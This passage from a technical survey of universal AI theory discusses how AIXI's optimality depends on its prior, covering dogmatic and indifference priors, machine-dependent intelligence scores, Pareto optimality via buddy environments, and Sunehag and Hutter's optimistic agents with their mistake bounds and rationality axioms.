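The result for the prediction task depends on the horizon. Hutter showed in 2005 that AIXI succeeds in sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward. When $\pi$ is about to guess wrongly, such an agent expects almost no reward from following $\pi$, so the condition $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$ does not hold.

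On a deterministic sequence, the agent makes fewer than $1/w$ errors, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment in $\xi'$. Under $\xi'$, the probability of the correct guess is at least the true environment's posterior weight, so the agent's preferred guess must have at least that probability too. If the preferred guess is wrong, the evidence rules out that share of the mixture, and the history's probability under $\xi'$ drops by at least $w$. This probability starts at 1 and never falls below $w$, which limits the number of errors to fewer than $1/w$. A dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 1/1024$ multiplies the bound by up to 1025, but the bound remains finite.

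A one-step horizon does not help in the bandit, however, because the punishment in $\nu$ begins on the same step as the deviation. Pulling the poor arm yields 0.1 immediately, while the agent values the other arm at less than 0.01, so it keeps pulling the poor arm.

The threat can also fail when $\pi$ has very poor prospects. If $\pi$ is "do nothing" and doing nothing brings no reward for long enough, the agent's expected reward may fall below $\varepsilon$, and it then has little to lose by trying something else. A designer can prevent this for the first $k$ steps by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them because the class contains environments in which that history leads to heaven. Some positive $\varepsilon$ is therefore smaller than all of these values, and with it AIXI copies $\pi$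 for $k$ steps.

Discounting makes the later steps unimportant. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 459$, AIXI's initial value is within 0.01 of the value of $\pi$ in every environment, including environments that no program can compute. Leike and Hutter's result is exact for an agent with a finite lifetime. For every deterministic policy, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only Bayes-optimal ones on all histories it can reach. The indifference prior, by contrast, is a single prior under which all policies tie.

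Finally, the class of environments has to contain suitable punishments. Ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon have none, because the agent can always recover in time. Leike notes that if the horizon stays bounded, a prior over these processes can still be dogmatic, because a long stretch without reward can remove nearly all the value the agent cares about.

### Intelligence scores that depend on the machine

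Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure, the Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy, is its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi,$$

where the values are those at the first step. The score is the policy's value in the mixture, so having the highest score and being Bayes-optimal at the start are the same thing. AIXI therefore has the highest score of all policies, provided that the measure and the agent use the same prior.

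AIXI can score extremely badly when its prior differs from the one used to score it. The policy that minimizes expected reward gets the lowest score, and a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to that score by storing the minimizer's early actions in a table. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate this computable policy. So for every universal mixture $\xi$, there is another universal prior that makes AIXI's score under $\xi$ almost the lowest possible.

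One can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure. For any deterministic version of AIXI, there is an environment that leads to hell after AIXI's first action and to heaven after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A dogmatic measure can also put any computable policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest score, including the policy of doing nothing.

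These results mean that "AIXI has the highest intelligence score" adds nothing to the statement that AIXI is Bayes-optimal under its own prior. The measure is still meaningful once someone has fixed the machine.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality seems to avoid this problem because its definition contains no prior. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high an initial value in every environment and a higher one in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. If some policy were at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average value would be higher than AIXI's, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average.

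In a small class, Pareto optimality rules out some policies. Take the class containing a two-armed bandit with success rates of 2/3 and 1/3 and the same bandit with the arms swapped. In either bandit, a policy that switches arms after each win and stays after each loss is on the better arm with probability 1/3 from the second pull on. The opposite policy, which stays after a win and switches after a loss, is on the better arm with probability 2/3. If both policies start with the same arm, the second does better in both bandits, so the first is not Pareto optimal in this class.

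In the class of all computable environments, the perverse policy is Pareto optimal, and so is every other policy. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call buddy environments, which reward one policy and punish a rival:

1. Suppose that a policy $\tilde\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment and better in one. The two must differ somewhere, so there is a history that both can produce and after which they choose different actions. Take a shortest one, say of $k-1$ steps, and call the next action of $\pi$ there $\alpha$.
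2. The buddy environment plays back the percepts of this history, whatever the agent does. At step $k$ it checks the agent's action. If the action is $\alpha$, every reward from then on is 1, and otherwise every reward is 0.
3. Both policies act identically before step $k$ and receive the same rewards. Then $\pi$ goes to heaven and $\tilde\pi$ goes to hell. The value of $\pi$ is higher by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, the share of the discount weight that remains at step $k$, which contradicts the assumption about $\tilde\pi$.

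The buddy environment for the perverse policy and its rival gives a reward of 1 for the first pull, then 1 forever if the agent switches arms and 0 forever if it stays. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the perverse policy's value in this environment is 0.9 higher than its rival's.

The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it needs only a finite list of percepts and a single action. It also has only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments. Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomize, using a buddy environment that rewards an action that $\pi$ takes with a higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does.

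In 2005, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike argues that every result still supporting this is either trivial or dependent on the prior, and that AIXI is therefore a theory of intelligence relative to a prior.

### Whether such priors are contrived

One could object that no sensible designer would choose a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind their bad priors are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without simply picking one.

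One proposal is the rule already mentioned, which requires short translations, or compilers, in both directions between the designer's machine $U'$ and a standard machine $U$. Leike gives upper bounds for three bad priors, where $K$ is the length of the shortest description on $U$:

| Prior | Bits $U$ needs to imitate $U'$ | Bits $U'$ needs to imitate $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of $m$ steps | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
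| Dogmatic prior for the policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | $K(U) + K(\text{PA})$ + a constant | 0 |

Unlike the indifference prior for long lifetimes, many dogmatic priors pass this test. With $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate $U$. The number of extra bits $U$ needs to imitate the dogmatic machine depends mainly on the complexity of $\pi$. A dogma about a policy with a million bits of arbitrary instructions would fail the test, but "always pull arm A" and "do nothing" have very short descriptions. If arm A gives a reward of 0.5, even $\varepsilon = 1/4$ is small enough to keep the agent pulling it once the agent expects that reward, and the dogmatic machine then needs only 2 extra bits to imitate $U$.

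The Gödel prior exposes another weakness of the requirement. It targets AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI that acts only on programs whose value estimates it can prove correct in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The machine $U'$ first searches for a contradiction in PA for a limited number of steps and outputs an impossible value if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the search never succeeds, so $U'$ behaves exactly like $U$ and needs no compiler to imitate it. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* cannot verify any program. Two machines that always produce the same outputs can therefore lead the agent to behave differently.

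In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to identify natural machines without first choosing a standard one. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. His example of a bad machine uses a string $s$ of a million random bits, to which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The bad machine prints $s$ whenever its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest. It therefore gives $s$ a probability above 1/2. The bad machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the bad one.

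To make this precise, he considered a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and then behaves like some machine, possibly a different one. If that machine is universal, the walk can move to it. The walk should visit easily imitated machines often and unnatural ones rarely. If the long-run frequencies of these visits settled to a fixed distribution, it would provide natural weights for the machines.

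Müller proved that no such distribution exists. Some machines form an endless chain in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the chain may never leave it, which Müller compares to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but someone has to choose the set.

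He also gives a reason to expect that other attempts will fail. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, one could write down the particles' positions first and then their velocities, or the reverse, and neither order is the correct one. Similarly, any computable renaming of a machine's outputs gives another machine that is just as natural. A renaming can be drastic for a reward-seeking agent. For example, swapping the rewards 0 and 1 turns every heaven into a hell with a program of the same length.

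The objection still has some force. On a machine that people would ordinarily choose, a program for $\nu$ has to include $\pi$ and the rule for punishing deviations from it. A program that rewards the same deviation with heaven would be about equally long, so the threat and the promise may largely cancel out. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that some universal priors are dogmatic, but it gives no reason to think that AIXI on an ordinary machine would follow an arbitrary policy.

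An agent may stop exploring even when it is much less than 99 per cent sure of a threat. In the earlier example with a sure reward of 0.5 and a 40 per cent chance that B always gives 1, trying B had a value of 0.67. Suppose the agent also gives probability $p$ to an environment that punishes any departure from A. The value of trying B is then only $0.67\,(1-p)$, which is below 0.5 if $p$ is above about 25 per cent. As long as the agent stays with A, its experience cannot lower $p$. A designer with no strong views about hidden punishments could easily choose a prior that puts $p$ above this threshold without noticing.

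### How recent work describes AIXI's optimality

The most careful recent descriptions of AIXI, such as the one by Genewein and colleagues (including Legg and Hutter), present its optimality as relative to its prior. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise define AIXI as the policy that maximizes expected utility in a universal mixture. They add that it is hard to prove objective guarantees of optimality or convergence for agents meant to succeed in so many environments.

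Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, report that AIXI is not strongly asymptotically optimal in general and give the dogmatic prior as a notable example. They note that the standard prior based on program length becomes dogmatic with a suitable choice of reference machine, and they suggest adding exploration as a remedy. They write that one can choose a bad prior for which AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour. Orseau's theorem is stronger because it applies to every universal prior.

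Other papers still repeat older or looser statements. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) calls AIXI Pareto optimal and self-optimizing, and Meulemans and colleagues list both as attractive properties. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, and AIXI is not self-optimizing. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes an agent "performing optimally across all computable environments", although it defines the prior relative to a fixed universal machine. The phrase is correct only if it refers to the agent's average performance across environments, weighted by that prior.

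Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) go further in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, stating that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in the true environment whenever that environment has non-zero prior probability. Orseau's theorem contradicts this. With a dogmatic prior, the claim fails even for a two-armed bandit in which each arm's reward is fixed.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Against a dogmatic prior, the kind of data would matter more than the amount. A history in which the agent follows $\pi$ has the same probability under $\nu$ and $\xi$, however long it is, so training on it does not weaken the threat. Conditioning the agent on a history in which it departs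 from $\pi$ and then receives a positive reward would remove the threat immediately.

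## How optimistic agents obtain their guarantees

An agent with a dogmatic prior could refute its false belief with a single test, but it never runs the test. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that runs such tests because it acts on whichever hypothesis predicts the most reward, however improbable. In 2012, they proved that this optimistic agent eventually acts optimally in every environment in a finite class of deterministic environments. In 2015, they improved the bounds, extended the results to larger classes and argued that optimism is rational.

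### Acting on the best hypothesis still in play

The simplest version of the agent starts with a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments, without any prior weights. It then repeats three steps:

1. Among all policies and all environments that fit the history so far, it picks the policy $\pi^*$ and the environment $\nu^*$ that together have the highest value.
2. It follows $\pi^*$, and after every percept it deletes the environments that predicted something else.
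3. When it has to delete $\nu^*$ itself, it returns to step 1.

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untried arm B gives either always 1 or always 0. An optimistic agent acts on the hypothesis that predicts more reward, so it pulls B. If the reward is 1, it keeps pulling B. If the reward is 0, it rules out that hypothesis and pulls A from then on, having lost 0.5 once. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent tries B only if it assigns a probability above 1/11 to B always giving 1, while the optimistic agent tries B regardless of that probability.

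An optimistic agent can keep a false hypothesis forever without harm. Suppose its current hypothesis is that arm B gives a reward of 1 and a third arm, C, gives 0, while C really gives 0.8. The agent pulls B, gets 1 every time and never learns C's true reward, but it doesn't need to because B is better. A Bayes-optimal agent can keep underestimating the best arm, but an optimistic agent that has stopped deleting hypotheses already gets at least as much reward as it could under any remaining hypothesis.

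### Why the agent ends up acting optimally

The true environment $\mu$ belongs to the class and never makes a wrong prediction, so the agent never deletes it. Since the class is finite, there is a last deletion at some step $T$. From then on the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi^*$ chosen for a fixed hypothesis $\nu^*$, and everything that $\nu^*$ predicts comes true. Write $\pi^\circ$ for the optimistic agent, $\mathcal{M}_t$ for the environments it has not deleted, and $B_t$ for the best promise among them, which is the largest $V_\nu^*(h_t)$ of any $\nu$ in $\mathcal{M}_t$. Then, for every $t \ge T$,

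$$V_\mu^{\pi^\circ}(h_t) = V_{\nu^*}^{\pi^*}(h_t) = B_t \ge V_\mu^*(h_t).$$

The first equality holds because $\mu$ and $\nu^*$ produce the same rewards under the agent's actions. The inequality holds because $\mu$ is one of the environments in $\mathcal{M}_t$. No policy can do better than the best one for $\mu$, so the agent is optimal.

The second equality could fail if another hypothesis had come to offer a higher value since the agent chose $\nu^*$. Sunehag and Hutter rule this out using the time-consistency of geometric discounting. Suppose that ten steps after the choice, the highest achievable value is 0.9 in a rival environment and only 0.8 in $\nu^*$. Both environments must have predicted the same rewards for those ten steps, or the agent would have deleted one of them. So at the time of the choice, acting in the same way for ten steps and then switching to the rival's best policy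 already had a higher value in the rival environment than $\pi^*$ had in $\nu^*$, and the agent would have picked that plan instead.

This result is stronger than strong asymptotic optimality because the gap becomes exactly zero after finitely many steps. It does not conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem, which concerns the infinite class of all deterministic computable environments.

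Hutter's self-optimizing theorem does not extend this success to the Bayes-optimal agent, because it requires policies that can take over at a late step and be nearly optimal immediately. An optimist that takes over from an agent that has only pulled A still has to test B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the test lowers the value by 0.05 if B is bad, whether the optimist takes over at the start or after a million steps.

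### Counting the mistakes

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum. They measure value as an unnormalised discounted sum of rewards, which ranges from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the maximum is 10, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is a tolerance of 1 per cent of the maximum.

Let $\ell$ be the number of steps after which the remaining rewards can add at most $\varepsilon$ to the sum, which is 44 here. If the current hypothesis predicts the next 44 steps correctly, the agent receives all the reward it expected from them, and falls short of the promised sum by at most 0.1. The promise was at least as high as the true optimum. A larger shortfall is therefore possible only during the 44 steps before the agent deletes its current hypothesis, and with $|\mathcal{M}|$ environments that happens at most $|\mathcal{M}|-1$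 times. Since $\ell = \ln(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))/\ln\gamma$ and $-\ln\gamma \ge 1-\gamma$, the number of such steps is at most

$$(|\mathcal{M}|-1)\,\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For ten environments and a tolerance of 1 per cent, this is about 414 when $\gamma = 0.9$ (where $\varepsilon = 0.1$) and about 4,145 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. If an arm gives a reward of 1 for a million steps and then stops, an optimistic agent that expected the reward to continue forever makes its mistakes around step 1,000,000. The bound also grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so exact optimality needed the separate proof.

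The bound is nearly useless for a class of a billion environments, but in general the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to the size of the class, as in the earlier problem of finding the one rewarded action among $N$.

### Classes built from laws

Most useful classes have more structure than this, so one observation can rule out many environments at once. Sunehag and Hutter describe such classes with laws, which are rules that predict some features of the next percept in some situations and make no prediction otherwise. "Pressing button 3 gives a reward of 1" is a law about one action. A set of laws defines an environment if it is complete (its laws together predict every feature in every situation) and coherent (no two of its laws ever disagree).

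If each of 20 buttons always gives a reward of 1 or always gives a reward of 0, there are $2^{20}$ possible environments, or about a million, but 40 laws, two for each button, are enough to describe them all. Sunehag and Hutter's own example, a fixed list of $m$ binary features, has the same structure, with $2^m$ environments and $2m$ laws.

Whenever an environment makes a wrong prediction, one of its laws does too, and the agent can discard that law along with every environment that uses it. Coherence is required because, if one law could overrule another, a law's failure in one environment would not count against it in the rest. The bound now contains $|\mathcal{T}| - l$ in place of $|\mathcal{M}|-1$, where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of laws and $l$ is the smallest number of laws that makes up a complete environment. For the 20 buttons, $|\mathcal{T}| - l = 40 - 20 = 20$. With $\gamma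 = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls from 48 million steps to about 921. The agent acts as it did before, and the bound is lower only because it is computed from the number of laws instead of the number of environments.

Markov decision processes benefit even more. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, the rewards are known, and each action in each state always leads to the same next state. There are then $10^{40}$ possible environments but only 400 laws of the form "action 2 in state 5 leads to state 7". Each environment consists of 40 laws, one for each state and action, so the agent has to give up its current hypothesis at most 360 times. This bound can be lowered to 40, because a single observed transition determines which law holds for its state and action.

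In *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) extend the idea to stochastic laws. They propose the number of laws needed to generate a class as a natural measure of its complexity.

### Environments with chance

Observations may never conclusively refute a hypothesis that involves chance. For example, an arm with a success rate of 1/3 can win ten times in a row. The stochastic version of the agent therefore deletes an environment once the probability of the percepts so far under that environment falls below a fraction $z$ of their highest probability under any environment in the class. The agent also has to choose its hypothesis again at every step, because new evidence can lower the reward expected under a hypothesis without leading to its deletion.

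This agent can delete the true environment by bad luck. For any one false environment, the chance that the observed data ever become $1/z$ times as probable under it as under the true environment is at most $z$. Adding up these chances over the false environments shows that the agent keeps the true environment with probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. With ten environments and $z = 0.001$, this lower bound is 99.1 per cent.

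If the agent never deletes the true environment, the rest of the proof resembles the deterministic case. A generalization of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that each false environment either becomes so improbable that the agent deletes it, or comes to give nearly the same predictions as the true environment under the agent's policy. Eventually, that policy has nearly the same value in all remaining environments. The agent chose it because it offered the highest value achievable in any of them, and the true environment is among them, so the policy's true value comes within any given $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and stays there. The agent narrowly misses strong asymptotic optimality because this result holds only with probability $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, and the standard requires probability 1.

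In the earlier example, B has a success rate of either 2/3 or 1/3, and A yields a reward of 0.5. Each loss on B halves the odds that B is good. With $z = 0.01$, the optimist keeps pulling B until losses outnumber wins by seven, because $1/2^7$ is the first power of one half below 0.01.

| | Bayes-optimal agent with equal weights, γ = 0.9 | Optimist, z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves B when losses lead by | 2 | 7 |
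| Chance of abandoning a good B | 25% | 0.8% |
| Expected number of pulls of a bad B | 6 | 21 |
| Average gain in value over always choosing A | 0.038 | 0.015 |

The optimist hardly ever abandons a good arm, but it gives up more than half of the average gain at $\gamma = 0.9$. With a smaller $z$, it would abandon good arms even less often and give up more of the average gain.

Chance also makes learning slower. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent called MERL, for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. Among $N$ stochastic environments, the number of steps at which MERL is more than $\varepsilon$ from optimal is, with high probability, at most of the order

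$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than such factors. Their hard case has $N$ actions and $N$ environments, with a different action slightly better than the others in each. Halving the tolerance here multiplies the bound by about four, whereas in the deterministic case it adds only a few steps for each environment.

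MERL tests its hypotheses by comparing the reward each one predicted over a period with the reward received. It cannot estimate transition probabilities from repeated visits to the same situation, because in a general environment no history occurs twice. Sunehag and Hutter proved that an optimistic agent using the same test makes about as few errors as MERL when $\gamma = 0$, and conjectured that this also holds for larger $\gamma$.

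### The line environment

The earlier example with six states in a row shows how much reward an agent can lose by running a test. To learn whether the last state gives +1 or −1, the agent has to leave a state with reward 0 and pass through four that give −1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that knew the last state gave +1 would go there, but a Bayes-optimal agent that gives both cases equal weight stays where it is.

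The optimist acts on the good environment and sets out. If it is right, it collects four rewards of −1 and then +1 at every step, with a discounted sum of

$$\frac{2\gamma^4 - 1}{1-\gamma} = 3.12.$$

If it is wrong, it finds −1 at the end and walks back, for a total of nine rewards of −1:

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^9}{1-\gamma} = -6.13.$$

| Discounted sum of rewards, γ = 0.9 | Good end | Bad end | Average |
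|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 3.12 | −6.13 | −1.50 |
| Bayes-optimal agent with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed agent | 3.12 | 0 | 1.56 |

These sums are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The text of the 2015 paper appears to swap the names of the two environments once, where it says in which of them the walk is optimal.)

The optimist makes a mistake by the standard of Bayes-optimality, but it takes its loss in the bad environment only once, while the Bayes-optimal agent in the good environment is 3.12 below the attainable sum at every step. Without discounting, an optimist that ran for 1,000 steps would collect 992 in the good environment and −9 in the bad one.

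An optimistic agent explores only if exploring would be better than staying in the most favorable environment it considers possible. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the walk yields only −0.90 even in the good environment, so the agent stays where it is.

### Optimism over several priors

An agent can also be Bayesian and optimistic at once. Sunehag and Hutter first ask when an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent with a single mixture $\xi$ succeeds. They show that its value converges to the optimum if the mixture dominates the true environment $\mu$ and if, with probability 1, from some step on

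$$V_\xi^*(h_t) \ge V_\mu^*(h_t).$$

On-policy convergence gives a short proof that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal. The reward the agent obtains approaches the reward it expects, $V_\xi^*$, which optimism keeps at least as high as the best attainable. The agent that never tries a good arm B is not optimistic enough, since it expects 0.5 when 1 is attainable.

A designer can try to meet the condition by adding hypotheses. For the line, Sunehag and Hutter suggest adding a third environment with a very high reward in the last state, which makes the mixture optimistic enough for the agent to set out at any $\gamma$. The reward needed depends on the weights. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal weights, a reward of 1 is enough, because two of the three environments then have a good end. If the third environment has a weight of only 0.01, its reward must exceed about 23. The agent is still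 Bayes-optimal, but with a more optimistic prior.

Their other approach keeps several mixtures side by side. Sunehag and Hutter, in *Optimistic AIXI*, give the agent a finite set $\Xi$ of mixtures, and it follows

$$\pi^\circ \in \arg\max_\pi \max_{\xi \in \Xi} V_\xi^\pi(h),$$

choosing again at every step. The second convergence theorem states that this agent's value approaches the optimum if every mixture in $\Xi$ dominates the truth and, from some step on, at least one of them is optimistic at any given time. It need not always be the same one. The agent may thus act on one mixture now and another a step later, so the proof pieces together a single environment from whichever mixture is in use after each history. That environment promises at least as much as any mixture in the set. Since all the mixtures come to agree on what the agent's policy will earn, the agent really earns nearly that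 much.

Suppose one prior gives a 5 per cent chance that B is good and another gives 20 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best value under the first prior is 0.5, from staying with A, and the best value under the second is $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, from trying B. The agent acts on the second prior and tries B. If the two priors gave 5 and 8 per cent, staying with A would be best under both and the agent would never try B, so a second prior helps only if it gives B a high enough chance of being good.

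Using several priors protects an optimistic agent well against dogmatic ones. Let $\Xi$ contain an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and its dogmatic version $\xi'$. The possibility of hell in $\xi'$ can only lower a policy's value, so $\xi'$ never assigns a policy a higher value than $\xi$ does. Apart from ties, the agent therefore behaves as if $\xi'$ were not in $\Xi$. A prior that falsely predicted heaven would affect the agent, because the agent would act on the prediction. If the predicted path led into a trap, the agent could not correct the mistake.

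No finite set of mixtures can meet the conditions of the second theorem in every computable environment. If one did, a deterministic version of the agent would be strongly asymptotically optimal in all of them, which Lattimore and Hutter proved impossible.

### Whether optimism is irrational

A standard argument for Bayesian agents is that anyone who chooses consistently must act as if they had a single probability distribution. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of this argument for agents that learn from rewards. A bet is a list $x = (x_1,\dots,x_m)$ of the rewards, positive or negative, that the agent receives for each of $m$ possible outcomes, and $-x$ is the other side of the same bet. They require four things of a rational agent:

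- It accepts or rejects every bet, or is willing to do either.
- It accepts $x$ exactly when it rejects $-x$.
- If it accepts two bets, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of them.
- It accepts a sure profit and does not reject it.

It follows that there are unique probabilities $p_i$ such that the agent accepts a bet when $\sum_i p_i x_i$ is positive and rejects it when the sum is negative. Geometrically, the accepted bets lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and the vector of probabilities is perpendicular to that plane. Choosing a policy for the next $T$ steps is also a bet, whose outcomes are the possible histories, so an agent that satisfies these axioms maximizes its value in a single mixture. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, both this paper and its successor take the rewards as given. They address only which agents are rational in pursuing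 those rewards.

The optimistic agent violates the second requirement, so the 2015 paper replaces the axioms with weaker ones. If the agent rejects one side of a bet, it must accept the other, but it may also accept both. Consistency now applies to rejection, so the agent must reject the sum of any two bets it rejects. It must also reject sure losses. Such an agent acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepts a bet when at least one of them gives the bet a positive expected reward. Economists following Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already used sets of priors, but to describe cautious people, who judge each option by its worst case rather than its best. Wyeth and Hutter also arrive at sets of distributions, known as imprecise probabilities, when they extend AIXI to goals other than reward.

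One objection to optimistic agents is that a bookmaker can exploit them. Suppose an agent considers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for heads. One bet pays 1 on heads and costs 1.10 on tails, and another pays 1 on tails and costs 1.10 on heads. Each bet has an expected reward of 0.16 under the more favorable probability, so the agent accepts both and loses 0.10 however the coin lands. An agent with a single probability would accept at most one.

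Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent choosing actions takes one bet at a time, so nobody can sell it this pair of bets. They add that the agent often learns a bet's outcome only by accepting it, so what it learns from a losing bet can help it earn more later.

The first reply removes the sure loss, but the agent may still accept poor bets one after another. On a fair coin, each of the two bets loses 0.05 on average. If the fair coin is among its hypotheses, the stochastic optimist typically deletes the other two hypotheses within a few hundred flips and then rejects both bets. But when the agent can watch the coin without betting, it could have learned the same thing without the losses. Optimism is useful only where the second reply applies, and Sunehag and Hutter themselves note that multiple priors are usually paired with caution when the agent only predicts.

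The second reply also needs another premise, because a Bayes-optimal agent already counts the rewards it expects from learning. In the line environment with $\gamma = 0.9$, it has calculated that the information at the far end isn't worth the reward it would lose by going there. Sunehag and Hutter supply the premise by saying that the strict axioms suit an agent that can plan its whole life, while the weaker ones suit an agent that can only plan over a much shorter horizon than its designer cares about. Such an agent leaves out most of what it could gain from learning, and optimism partly makes up for this. A designer who cares about 1,000 steps, but whose agent can only plan with $\gamma = 0.9$, therefore has good reason to prefer the optimist on the line. But if $\gamma = 0.9$ expresses what the designer wants, and the equal weights express what the designer believes, the average of −1.50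 is simply a loss.

Even the weaker axioms exclude some agents. Sunehag and Hutter call agents with phases of pure exploration "irrational", including MERL, which follows the policy whose value its hypotheses disagree about most. If one option is certain to return 0.9 and another returns between 0 and 0.3, MERL may try the second only because its return is uncertain, even though it cannot be better. An optimistic agent never does this, but it does prefer an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 to one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. If all returns in each range are equally likely, the option it prefers averages 0.525 and the other averages 0.75.

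### What the choice of hypotheses decides

The guarantees for optimistic agents contain no prior weights, but the designer still has to choose the class of environments. In a finite deterministic class, every environment counts equally, even one the designer considers a one-in-a-billion possibility, and environments outside the class don't count at all.

Suppose that arm A always gives a reward of 0.9 and that 1,000 other arms give none. If the class includes the possibility that any of these other arms gives 1, the optimist tries each in turn and loses 900 in reward before it settles on A. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its initial value is about 0.00004. If the designer leaves those possibilities out, the optimist pulls A from the start and has a value of 0.9. A Bayes-optimal agent that gives each of the other arms a one-in-a-million chance of giving a reward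 of 1 also has a value of 0.9. Leaving a hypothesis out of the optimist's class expresses the same judgement as giving it a small weight in a Bayesian's prior, but more crudely.

Including every environment does not work either. The earlier class of all lists of rewards for a lifetime of two steps contains 64 environments. Whatever the agent sees in its first step, some of the remaining environments reward action 0 next and others reward action 1. At either step, each action leads to full reward in some remaining environment, so optimism gives no reason to prefer one action over the other, just as the uniform prior gave none. The theorem does not help because it allows the agent to drop its hypothesis 63 times, and the agent lives for only two steps.

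In an infinite class, the order of the hypotheses also matters. The class of all computable environments is not compact, which means roughly that no finite subset comes close to all the others. Lattimore and colleagues show that no finite bound on the number of mistakes holds for this whole class. Sunehag and Hutter's agent for countable classes starts with a few environments and adds others from a list over time. In the deterministic case with $\gamma = 0$, where only the next reward matters, they prove that the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if $N(t)$, the number of environments allowed by step $t$, grows more slowly than $t$. For larger $\gamma$, each addition can cause further errors, up to about 92 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

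If $N(t) = \sqrt{t}$, the agent has considered at most 1,000 environments after a million steps. An environment in position 5,000 on the list is not considered until step 25 million, and the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent in that environment before then. A slower schedule makes errors rarer once the true environment is under consideration, but the agent takes longer to reach it. Listing environments by program length would be a natural choice, but the order would then depend again on an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

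The same holds for Optimistic AIXI. Sunehag and Hutter propose choosing a few universal machines that seem natural, such as ones based on the programming languages C and Haskell or on the lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for computation. They write that this reduces the problem of choosing a machine but does not fully resolve it, and that a full resolution may be impossible. In the heaven-and-hell pair, suppose that one machine's prior gives probability 0.60 to heaven being behind action 0 and another's gives 0.67 to heaven being behind action 1. The agent takes action 1, because its expected reward under the second prior is higher than that of action 0 under the first. The second prior's greater confidence may come only from a slightly shorter program.

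## Other ways to explore enough: sampling, seeking information and random actions

The guarantees for optimistic agents mostly cover finite classes of environments, or agents that care only about the next reward. Other agents explore by drawing hypotheses at random, looking for information or taking random actions. Some of them come to act almost optimally in every computable environment.

### What is possible in every computable environment

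In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter asked which policies can be asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function, because a high reward may require repeating a poor action, "down", many times in a row, which such a policy has stopped doing.

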